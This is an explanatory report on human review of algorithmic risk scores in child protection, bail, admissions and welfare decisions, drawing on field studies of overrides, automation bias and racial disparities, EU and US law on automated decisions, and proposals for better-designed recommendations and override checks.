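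When teams see the score could matter more. The Colorado teams saw it before they settled on a decision, while it could still affect which questions they asked, but the Douglas County teams had already formed a view, which the score could only support or challenge. None of these studies tested the effect of timing directly, but it would explain why the notes changed in one county and the decisions rarely changed in the other.

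Northampton County's supervisors acted on high scores, while the screening teams mostly didn't. This might be because the supervisors had a different job, which was to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. A family's history may be a better guide to that than to whether a new phone call describes something the law treats as abuse.

The studies also differ in what they could detect. Grimon and Mills used hospital records to find the improvement among children with similar scores. The other studies of screening teams mostly looked at whether decisions moved with the score, so they could have missed the same benefit. The Colorado result could also be partly luck, since its main p-value is only just below 0.05. A second trial that tracked children's hospital records would help distinguish between these explanations.

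## Do advisers notice wrong scores, and do their overrides reduce disparities?

All of these studies assumed that advisers saw the score the tool was supposed to give. Soon after Allegheny County introduced its child-protection tool, a software fault showed some call screeners wrong scores. Researchers later used the fault to check whether staff had followed the wrong scores. They have also used the county's records to study whether human discretion widens or narrows disparities in the treatment of Black and white families.

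### The Allegheny tool today

In Pennsylvania, state staff first sort reports of concern about a child by the type of allegation. State law requires an investigation if a report alleges abuse as the law defines it. The county decides what to do about the rest, which mostly allege neglect. These discretionary referrals make up 85% of the data in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), and screeners use the score only for these referrals.

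The tool draws on the county's Data Warehouse, which links child-protection files with records from the courts, the jail and other services. It uses the records of everyone named in the referral, including parents, other children in the household and the alleged perpetrator. It doesn't use race. For each child in the home, it predicts whether a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates, and turns the prediction into a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

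Under the April 2024 rule, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number when the score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16 in the home. The default is to investigate, and closing the referral takes a supervisor's approval. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate, but screeners can choose to investigate without a supervisor's approval. Referrals in between get a number and no recommendation. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

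Allegheny County still uses the tool, according to its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, but the tool has drawn federal attention. Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that Justice Department lawyers were looking into concerns that it could discriminate against families with disabilities. In ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, a lawyer who filed one of the complaints about the tool says the department later opened a formal investigation. The department declined to comment.

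### When the scores were wrong

The fault affected the first version of the tool, which showed the higher of a removal score and a new-report score. Some database queries that ran during a call wrongly returned zero, so the tool could score a family with four earlier referrals as if it had none. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and only 10% of cases were off by more than five points.

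De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova published a first analysis in 2020. Their 2022 follow-up, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared 12,680 discretionary referrals from the 19 months before the tool was introduced with 10,946 from the 17 months after. For each later referral, the researchers had both the score shown on the screen and the score the tool should have shown.

They first checked that screeners were using the tool, since staff who ignored every score would also ignore the wrong ones. Before the tool, screeners investigated 65% of the referrals that would have scored high enough for the default, and afterwards they investigated 77%. For all other referrals, the rate fell from 61% to 49%. Investigations also seem to have become better targeted, because the share that led to services for the family rose from 14% to 17%, and the share that reopened an earlier case rose from 11%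 to 16%.

The main test compares referrals with the same correct score. Suppose two families should both have scored 16, but screeners saw 16 for one and 11 for the other. After adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. Screeners who simply followed the displayed score would have investigated the families with low scores less often. Those investigations also had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case, so the screeners had good reason to investigate.

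The results were less reassuring when the error was in the other direction. In 41 referrals, the notice calling for an investigation appeared when it shouldn't have. Screeners seem to have investigated these more often than similar referrals without the notice, and the investigations seem to have led to services less often. With only 41 cases, neither difference was statistically significant by the researchers' standard. Still, it would make sense if screeners found it harder to override a notice, which requires a supervisor's approval, than to disregard a score.

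Workers followed the score less when it was wrong, but that doesn't mean anyone noticed the fault. The fault didn't affect families at random, and those whose scores were too low were in more danger than other families with the same correct score. A screener who always gave most weight to the caller's account and a little to the score would have produced much the same figures without suspecting an error. So the study is good evidence that screeners didn't follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they could tell a wrong score from a right one.

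### What the screeners could see

Screeners had heard or read the allegation, which the tool didn't use. They could also open the records that the tool drew on. The fault had corrupted the tool's inputs but not the records, so a screener who looked at the file would still find the four earlier referrals. Many screeners had learned the job before the tool existed and were used to reading those files without it. Fogliato and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

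They managed this without knowing much about how the tool worked. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed the county's screeners for a 2022 study, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises. The screeners didn't know which data went into the score or how much each item counted, so staff sometimes changed a detail and ran the tool again to find out. Some also felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to take on the extra work of disagreeing.

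Screeners could make up for this error relatively easily because the correct information was in the file. If a clerk had entered another man's arrest under the father's name, the score and the file would both have been wrong, and reading the file would only have made the screener more confident in the score. Someone would have had to ask the family to learn the truth. The study therefore provides little evidence about private information like that held by Marta's adviser. It suggests that an agency shouldn't use a score as a reason to stop staff from reading the records, since the records seem to have helped protect families here.

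### Following too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission) or to act on a false alarm (an error of commission). In the classic example, some airline pilots came to rely on the cockpit's automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. In the research that Fogliato and colleagues review, complicated tasks and time pressure made people more likely to over-rely on such systems, and having to account for their decisions made them less likely to.

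Not all professionals have done as well as the Allegheny screeners. A 2012 study by Bushway and colleagues examined Maryland sentencing cases in which human error had produced the wrong recommendation. For violent offences, judges tended to be more lenient when the recommended sentence was mistakenly low and to discount it when it was mistakenly high, so errors in the defendant's favour were more likely to affect the sentence.

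In a more worrying experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people who monitored an algorithm's recommendations were *less* likely to intervene on the least accurate ones, according to Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. Lee and colleagues cite it as a case of mechanical oversight that left little to discretion. That may be why the result differs from the one in Allegheny County, where screeners had to reach a decision anyway and had plenty of other evidence about the family. A monitor who sees little besides the recommendation has no good way to tell a small error from a large one. Counting a monitor's interventions wouldn't reveal the problem, just as override rates didn't separate the better bail judges from the worse ones.

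Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a tool's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. It typically starts after people see the tool make a mistake, especially when they see it repeat the mistake. Giving people some control over the tool's output seems to reduce this aversion.

Staff can also disregard a tool without disliking it. In the Douglas County meetings, where scores rarely changed a decision, Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the algorithm.

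### Two scores for the same applicant

Even a tool that works as designed can give a person a somewhat arbitrary score. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about many individuals, because small choices in building a model affect its scores. If advisers follow the score closely, what happens to someone may depend on which model the agency happened to install.

Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the same information. The models differed only in that they were trained on slightly different past data. Each model sorted applicants into ten bands, and the two models chose different bands for more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's band the admissions officers would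 see. This way, they did not deliberately give anyone a score from a worse model.

They wanted to measure how much an applicant gains from the luckier score. Let $Y_i(a)$ be 1 if applicant $i$ gets in when officers see score $a$, and 0 otherwise. Write $a_i^{+}$ for the more favourable of the applicant's two scores and $a_i^{-}$ for the less favourable. The average gain is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_i(a_i^{+}) - Y_i(a_i^{-})\,\right]$$

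In a comparison of randomly assigned groups of applicants, the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to the average chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

So an applicant's outcome didn't depend on which model the university used. But the experiment can't show whether the officers weighed the score sensibly or barely looked at it, since both would give an average gain of about zero. The university meant the score as a rough guide to which applications to read early or more closely, and it used no cutoffs. The experiment varied only which score officers saw, so it also doesn't show how experts respond when a tool tells them how uncertain a score is.

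Ignoring the score protects people from arbitrary predictions, but it also prevents accurate predictions from improving decisions. The Allegheny screeners responded more usefully. Their decisions moved towards the tool's predictions overall, but they still investigated the families it had scored too low.

### Investigations of Black and white families

About 13.5% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but around half of the referrals involve a Black child. The disparity therefore starts with the people who report families, before any screener or score is involved. Screeners can then widen or narrow it when they choose whom to investigate.

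Fogliato and colleagues compared investigation rates in three situations. To estimate the rates under the tool alone, they assumed the same total number of investigations, all going to the highest-scoring referrals.

| | Referrals with a Black child | Other referrals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone (estimated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

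Cheng and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison and, according to Lee and colleagues, found a gap of 20% for the algorithm alone and 9% for the workers' actual decisions. The pattern is similar for income. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, screeners using the tool investigated 58% of referrals from neighbourhoods where at least a fifth of households were poor, and 57% of the others. If they had followed the tool alone, they would have investigated 65% and 54%, respectively.

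Screeners narrowed the racial gap because they also relied on things other than the score. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that screeners overrode high scores more often for Black families. Screeners responded to a higher score in much the same way whatever the child's race.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that such comparisons are purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to run without people. They are right about the county's intentions, but the comparison is still the relevant one for predicting what would happen if the county took away the screeners' discretion.

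Rittenhouse and colleagues asked instead what changed when the tool was introduced. They used 79,725 discretionary referrals from 2010 to September 2019 and recalculated scores back to 2013 with one version of the tool to make them comparable. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool's introduction reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among referrals with the same score and similar allegations, the gap had been 6.4 points and fell by about half.

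They also looked at removals. Here they could use abuse reports that the county must investigate by law as a comparison group, because the score plays no part in those. Relative to that group, the racial gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or about half, although the estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

### How both findings can hold

People made the tool's decisions more equal, and the tool made people's decisions more equal. An invented example shows that both can happen at once. Suppose a county receives referrals for 100 Black children and 100 white children and can investigate 80 of the 200. Fifty of the Black children and 30 of the white children have high scores.

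| | Black children investigated (high score + low score) | White children investigated (high score + low score) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 50 + 0 = 50 | 30 + 0 = 30 | 20 |
| Screeners alone | 30 + 18 = 48 | 15 + 17 = 32 | 16 |
| Screeners with the tool | 35 + 10 = 45 | 21 + 14 = 35 | 10 |

If the tool's score alone determines who is investigated, every child with a high score is investigated and nobody else is, so the whole difference in scores between Black and white children becomes a difference in investigations. Screeners working alone give the score less weight, but they investigate Black children more often than white children with the same score. They investigate 60% of high-scoring Black children and 50% of high-scoring white children, and the difference is similar among low-scoring children.

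With the tool, the screeners in the example investigate 70% of children with high scores and 20% of those with low scores, whatever their race. The tool makes them more consistent, and they also consider the allegation, so their decisions don't depend on the score alone. The racial gap in investigation rates is smaller than it would be with either the tool or the screeners alone.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that, in practice, screeners using the tool were still more likely to investigate Black children than white children with the same score. But the racial gap varied less from screener to screener. Of the 29 screeners with enough cases to compare, a few had very large gaps before the tool, and fewer did afterwards.

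### How much the tool itself did

The evidence that the tool narrowed the gap is less conclusive than the evidence that screeners' decisions were more equal than the tool's alone would have been. Fogliato and colleagues found a nine-point gap both before and after the tool was introduced, and their regressions showed no significant change. Their data covered a much shorter period, ending in 2017, and they compared Black children with all other children rather than with white children only. For referrals that should have triggered the default, their estimate suggests a smaller gap but is too imprecise to confirm this.

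Rittenhouse and colleagues' year-by-year estimates are also mixed. Across all referrals, the gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced, then partly returned. The improvement was largest among the referrals with the highest scores, at 6 points out of roughly 9, and it lasted there. For most of those referrals, the county's default is to investigate. The default therefore seems to have reduced the gap more than the score did, and it works by making it harder for staff to use their discretion. A county that shows its staff a score without a default might not get the same result.

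Rittenhouse and colleagues think that the tool mainly added high-risk white families to the investigations, which can narrow the gap without the county leaving more Black families alone. One sign is the rate of apparent misses, where the county closed a referral and a child went into foster care within six months. This rate fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families. Investigations that didn't lead to foster care also became less common overall, but more common among the highest scores.

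Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that children of both races were better off. This conclusion depends on how well foster care measures what a child needed. They accept that courts and caseworkers can remove children wrongly, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens, since investigators don't see the score.

Comparing families who have the same score has a similar problem. Scores partly reflect how closely agencies have watched a family, so if agencies have watched Black families more closely, treating families with the same score alike would preserve that inequality. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also compared children with the same estimated chance of entering foster care within six months if left at home. By that measure, the gap fell from about 9 or 10 points to between 6 and 7. This check is useful, but it again relies on foster care entry as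 the measure of risk.

Other changes in the county may explain some of the reduction in disparities. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) summarises an evaluation that the county commissioned. That evaluation also found smaller racial differences, and suggestive evidence that the difference in removals had disappeared, but it attributes the improvement to the tool together with the "surrounding policy and practice changes". Rittenhouse and colleagues say they know of no other changes to screening that explain the timing.

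Two of the three researchers behind the 2026 paper, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data analytics consulting company. The paper was peer reviewed, and other researchers can ask the county for the data. As with the Colorado trial, it would be worth having an unconnected team repeat the analysis, especially since Fogliato and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same tool.

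Elsewhere, overrides have narrowed some disparities and widened others. Swedish advisers narrowed the gap in programme places between immigrants and natives, and in the Colorado trial, teams with a score seemed to treat Black children more equally, though the trial included few Black children. In Kentucky, the state gave judges a recommended default based on risk scores. As Lee and colleagues recount, Albright found that judges were more likely to override it to impose harsher bail conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants. Their discretion widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

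## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

The Kentucky judges widened a racial gap by using their discretion, but many laws treat such discretion as a safeguard. Some let an agency use a score for important decisions only if a person takes part. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules, but they don't settle how good the review has to be.

### Decisions made without a person

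Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. A public agency that wants to automate benefits decisions will usually need such a law.

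In the leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court (the CJEU) read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, so an agency can break it even if the person affected never objects. The court also held that a law authorising automated decisions must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result.

Most of the agencies described so far could reply that an adviser makes their decisions. Under Baum and Laux's causal definition, this would be true even if the adviser signed every decision without reading it. European data protection authorities have been stricter, and their guidance, quoted in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

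### When the score is already a decision

The 2023 case began when a lender turned down a woman, known in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase the data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its methods in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

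Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it affects the person significantly. The court found that SCHUFA's score met all three conditions. "Decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability, and SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A credit agency's score therefore counts as an automated decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

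The court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The same gap could arise if an employment service bought scores from a company and its advisers nearly always followed them. How far the judgment extends to an agency that calculates its own scores is less clear, since that agency can explain both the score and the decision.

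It can also be hard to tell whether advisers draw strongly on a score. Swedish advisers followed about 91% of the recommendations for Independent Search, but near the cutoff the recommendation seems to have made no difference to their decisions. Advisers can often agree with a tool because both respond to the same facts.

Green reports that European and British regulators warn in their guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the tool too often. Suppose one adviser reads every file and finds good reason to override 3% of recommendations, while a colleague overrides 20% more or less at random. Judged by agreement alone, the careless adviser would seem to provide better oversight. An agency worried about Article 22 could therefore have a reason to encourage overrides that make its decisions worse.

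The European Commission has proposed GDPR amendments that would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). An early draft of the national governments' response appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing article remained in force.

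### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates the tool as well as the decision. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended in July 2026). Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any case and stop the system.

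The requirement to understand the system's limits fits the field evidence well, since that understanding may help explain why teams in the Colorado trial made better use of their score than those in Douglas County. The provision on automation bias is weaker, because people can know about the bias and still give in to it. Article 14 sets no test of whether reviewers' overrides improve decisions, so an agency could give its advisers a clear screen, a good manual and full authority to override, and still get results like those of the bail court.

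High-risk fields include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for these fields were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A job counsellor whose agency keeps its present tool unchanged may therefore have no rights under Article 14 for more than three years.

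The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, but now only have to take measures to support their learning. The regulation also allows organisations that use high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It recognises that bias can come from how an organisation uses a system, so an agency could perhaps use this provision to check whether its advisers treat groups differently when they override recommendations.

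### American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, train the people who oversee it, and offer those affected a way to appeal. Its memorandum did not cover counties such as Allegheny.

For public benefits, a much older rule may matter more. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before the authorities stop their payments. Recipients must be able to speak in person, because many can't argue their case well in writing. The rule applies whether a clerk or a computer first proposed stopping the payments.

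### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. He sorted them into three approaches and criticized all three.

| What the policy relies on | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Even nominal human involvement can get around the restriction |
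| Human discretion | 14 | People tend to override tools in harmful ways |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients don't reliably improve decisions |

Many of the policies in the first group let people ask for a human review after an automated decision. Green points out that the harm has already happened by then, and that many people don't know they can ask for a review or can't afford to pursue one.

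His objection to "meaningful" oversight rests on research into the three things it is usually said to require: authority to override the tool, an understanding of it, and independence from it. Judges already have the authority to override and often use it badly. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at finding its mistakes. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. More basically, agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its errors, which can be harder than making the original prediction.

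Green's second claim is that these policies make bad tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green thinks this reasoning is self-defeating, because there is no point in showing judges scores that are not allowed to change a sentence, and if the scores are allowed to change one, the court needed to ask whether they were good enough.

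Human oversight can also shift blame for a system's errors onto the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies that made the system blamed its users. Although the police chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, he blamed sloppy work by the detectives, who should have checked the match but hadn't chosen the system.

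### Evidence before deployment

Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why a tool is suitable, not that it remove the reviewers and let the tool decide. He would ban some uses outright. For the rest, suitability would depend on how trustworthy the tool is and how much the decision needs individual judgment. If the tool is poor and the decision needs a lot of judgment, people should decide without it.

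If people will work with the tool, Green would require the agency to show beforehand that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public to find obvious problems, then with the practitioners who will use the tool, and continuing to monitor once the tool is in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, in which the city council holds a public meeting before it votes. Green would assume that an agency's human oversight doesn't work until the agency has evidence that it does.

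The best reply is that this assumption is too pessimistic, since the Colorado teams later seemed to protect children better when they had a score. Green knew of the early finding that Allegheny's screeners had compensated for wrong scores, but treated it as an exception. The bail judges fit his argument much better. Because the results are mixed, an agency can't assume either way whether its own reviewers will help, which is a good reason to require evidence about each system.

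Laboratory tests may not be the right evidence, though. A counsellor who reads a written case in an experiment can't ask the job seeker a question, so the test leaves out the private information that is supposed to justify her discretion. The Colorado researchers needed real families and meetings, as well as hospital records, to find a benefit. A small randomised trial would test oversight better, even though it means using the tool on some people before anyone knows whether the oversight works.

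Good oversight wouldn't fully answer Green's second claim either, because reviewers might correct every error in a system that the agency had no good reason to use.

### South Africa's automated grant

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) accepted applications for the Social Relief of Distress grant only online. An automated system checked whether applicants qualified, without an interview like Marta's, and rejected anyone it judged to have an income above 624 rand a month.

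Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took SASSA, the Department of Social Development and the finance minister to court. On 23 January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria found several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional and invalid. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026) reports that, in the court's view, automation had unfairly excluded otherwise eligible people. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for 25 August 2026.

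The court also admitted the Global Center on AI Governance as a friend of the court, an outside party that offers arguments or expertise. The centre argues that such systems can discriminate and do harm if they lack safeguards. Lawyers at Wits represent the centre, so the university's account comes from participants in the case.

Applying an income limit requires much less judgment than deciding whether a child is safe, but an automated system can still get someone's income wrong. Suppose a man with no earnings borrows 700 rand from his sister for a funeral, and the system counts the loan as income. The system has applied the limit correctly, but to the wrong income. He could explain the mistake in a minute to an official with the power to correct it.

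### Being right and being heard

The man complains that the agency got his income wrong and that it rejected him without first letting him answer. Better data might fix the first problem, but the second would remain even if the system had been right about him.

Green cites the argument that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics or context, and research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. He also cites a scholar who doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. One can share that doubt and still think people should be able to answer the case against them before they lose their income.

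The accuracy ground supports an override only when the new fact is strong enough to change what the agency should do. The right to be heard requires that someone with the authority to change the decision listen, but it doesn't require that person to change it. If Tomas tells his adviser that interviews make him nervous, she should take him seriously but may still follow the recommendation.

Suppose an agency hears 100 rejected applicants and reverses ten decisions, four correctly and six wrongly. If only accuracy mattered, and wrongly accepting an applicant were as serious as wrongly rejecting one, the agency would do better to stop the hearings. But if applicants have a right to be heard, it should keep the hearings and ask for stronger evidence before reversing a decision. Officials would probably still make some mistakes, because people who are open to persuasion will sometimes be persuaded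 wrongly. Those mistakes are harder to accept when they harm someone else, such as a family that loses a housing place and wasn't there to argue its case.

Discretion doesn't always give the affected person a hearing. The bail judges had usually made up their minds before the defendant appeared, so the right to be heard is a weak justification for their overrides. A child-protection screener hears from the person who reported the family, and the family may not know about the call. Her discretion may still improve decisions, but it doesn't give the parents a chance to answer.

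## How can an agency get better overrides?

The law can require an adviser to be involved, but the agency decides what she sees on the screen, what she has to write down, who checks her work and how long she has with each person. Researchers have tested few of these choices separately, so an agency often has to rely on a single study or on its own reasoning.

### A score or a recommendation

An agency can show advisers a risk score alone or add a recommended action. Kentucky started with the score alone, then added a recommendation without changing how it calculated the score, which let Albright separate the effects of the two. In spring 2011, court staff phoned a judge within a day of each arrest and could mention whether a points checklist rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. Judges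 could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

The law called for a big change, since about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk but judges had been releasing people without money bail in only 32% of cases. To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright compared cases just below the high-risk cutoff with cases just above it, before and after the law. Near the cutoff, the recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16%, an increase of 30 to 40%. The estimate is a range because the law also required discussion of the risk level, which Albright estimates judges had already considered in about 80% of cases.

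Judges also became more lenient towards people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. The share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, even though judges hardly needed a checklist to know that these defendants were low risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less costly to the judge. In the model, a judge releases someone without money bail when

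$$P_m\,c_m \le P_d\,c_d$$

Here $P_m$ is the chance of misconduct after a lenient decision, and $P_d$ is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail. $c_m$ and $c_d$ are the harm each outcome would do to the judge's reputation. Suppose $P_m$ is 0.12, $P_d$ is 0.5, $c_m$ is 10 and $c_d$ is 2. The expected harm is 1.2 from leniency and 1 from money bail, so the judge sets bail. If the legislature's recommendation shifts some of the blame away from the judge and lowers $c_m$ to 7, the expected harm from leniency falls to 0.84 and the judge chooses leniency, even though the prediction is the same.

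The results fit this model, but the study didn't measure blame. Judges may instead have deferred to the legislature, or found it easier not to give a reason. The study measured what judges decided but not whether their decisions improved.

If recommendations affect decisions by changing who gets blamed, they also make overrides riskier for the adviser. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Those calls came partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment. An adviser with good private information may decide that using it isn't worth the risk to her career.

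An agency can limit this by recommending only one of the possible actions. Kentucky made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so a judge who released one wasn't contradicting advice. An agency that thinks fear makes its advisers too strict could do the same. If it mainly wants them to take more account of a family's history, a score without a recommendation may be enough, as it seems to have been in the Colorado trial.

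### When the tool should stay silent

McLaughlin and Spiess let the tool recommend an action, recommend against it, or make no recommendation. In their model, the adviser either follows a recommendation or ignores it and makes her own decision, as she does when there is no recommendation. A recommendation can therefore help only when it changes what she does, so a tool designed to be right as often as possible on its own may concentrate on the wrong cases.

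They tested this with 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Each participant judged 25 invented applicants and could win a bonus for a correct decision. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made perfect use of either the job or the personality type alone would have been right 76% of the time.

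The ordinary algorithm recommended hiring type-E applicants because most of them were good. But most were good partly because the group included engineers, whom participants could recognise without help. A second algorithm, designed to complement the participants, ignored the engineers and recommended against hiring type E, because fewer than half of the other type-E applicants were good.

| Advice that participants saw | Correct decisions |
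|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best guess for all applicants | 76.2% |
| The same, but silent about two types | 78.8% |
| Best guess for applicants who aren't engineers | 81.6% |
| The same, but silent about two types | 80.1% |

Participants using the complementary algorithm did better than people alone or the best algorithm alone, though they overrode its advice more often than the ordinary algorithm's (26% of decisions, against 20%). Many of those overrides were correct, because participants knew to hire the engineers. A perfectly rational person would have done best with the silent version of the complementary algorithm, but participants did about equally well with either version. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that the silent version's extra complexity cancelled out the gain.

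An employment service could apply the same idea to people who already have a job lined up. Having one was the most common recorded reason for the Swedish overrides. If advisers nearly always learn about the job at the interview, the service could fit its tool to everyone else.

An agency usually won't know so precisely what its advisers know. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore also propose a rule that learns from advisers' past mistakes. Suppose 100 people have identical records, and 51 of them need a programme. An ordinary tool that gives both kinds of error equal weight would recommend the programme for all 100 and be right about 51. Suppose also that advisers working without a tool gave places to 40 of these people, 36 of whom needed one, and left out 60, 15 of whom needed one. The advisers were right about 81 people.

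The tool should make no recommendation for these people. If 39 of the 60 had needed a place, it should recommend the programme, because reversing those decisions would correct 39 mistakes and create 21. The rule is safe as long as advisers are at least as likely to accept advice when they would otherwise have been wrong as when they would have been right.

To use the rule, an agency needs a record of what advisers decided before they had the tool, so it should start collecting one before launch. It also needs to know what would have happened under the opposite decision, which it often can't learn from its files. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest instead randomly assigning different recommendation rules to cases, leaving the final decision to the adviser, and keeping whichever rule leads to the best outcomes for each kind of case.

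A complementary tool has drawbacks. A new adviser who obeys every recommendation will do worse with it than with an ordinary tool. It is also awkward to explain to an applicant that the tool recommended against her type even though most people of her type were good. Unlike real advisers, participants in the experiment had a chart of how job, personality and quality were related. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received advice failed at least one question about how their algorithm worked, and the results for that group were too noisy to show much.

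An agency can also withhold the tool's recommendation until the adviser has formed her own view. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) cites an experiment in which wrong advice swayed people less if they had made their own judgment first. Correct advice may sway them less too. The Douglas County teams saw the score only after discussing the case, and they rarely changed their minds. But if the adviser records her first judgment, the agency at least keeps learning what she would have decided without the tool.

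### Checking the reasons for overrides

Many agencies ask for a reason when someone overrides a tool, but far fewer check whether the reasons were good. The US federal probation system has unusually complete records. Its officers use 15 facts to place each person in one of four risk levels, and can then move the person up or down. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) followed 259,571 people for two years after their first assessment. Officers overrode the risk level for 10.6% of them, nearly always raising it.

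The table shows how well the levels ranked the people whose officers had overridden the tool. The measure is the chance that someone who was later rearrested had a higher level than someone who wasn't, counting ties as half. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Reason for the override | People | Tool's level | Level after the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
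| Other policies, such as those on severe mental illness | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Overrides made the ranking worse in every group. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* reports a similar result from Ontario, where 94% of overrides raised the risk level and the adjusted levels generally predicted less well.

The largest drop in the federal data came from a policy rather than officers' individual judgment. Officers moved 93% of the people in the sex-offence group to the top level, so the level no longer distinguished between them. But the policy also had a purpose besides prediction. Officers were supposed to start these people at the top while they assessed how dangerous each one was, and a count of all rearrests is a poor measure of that danger.

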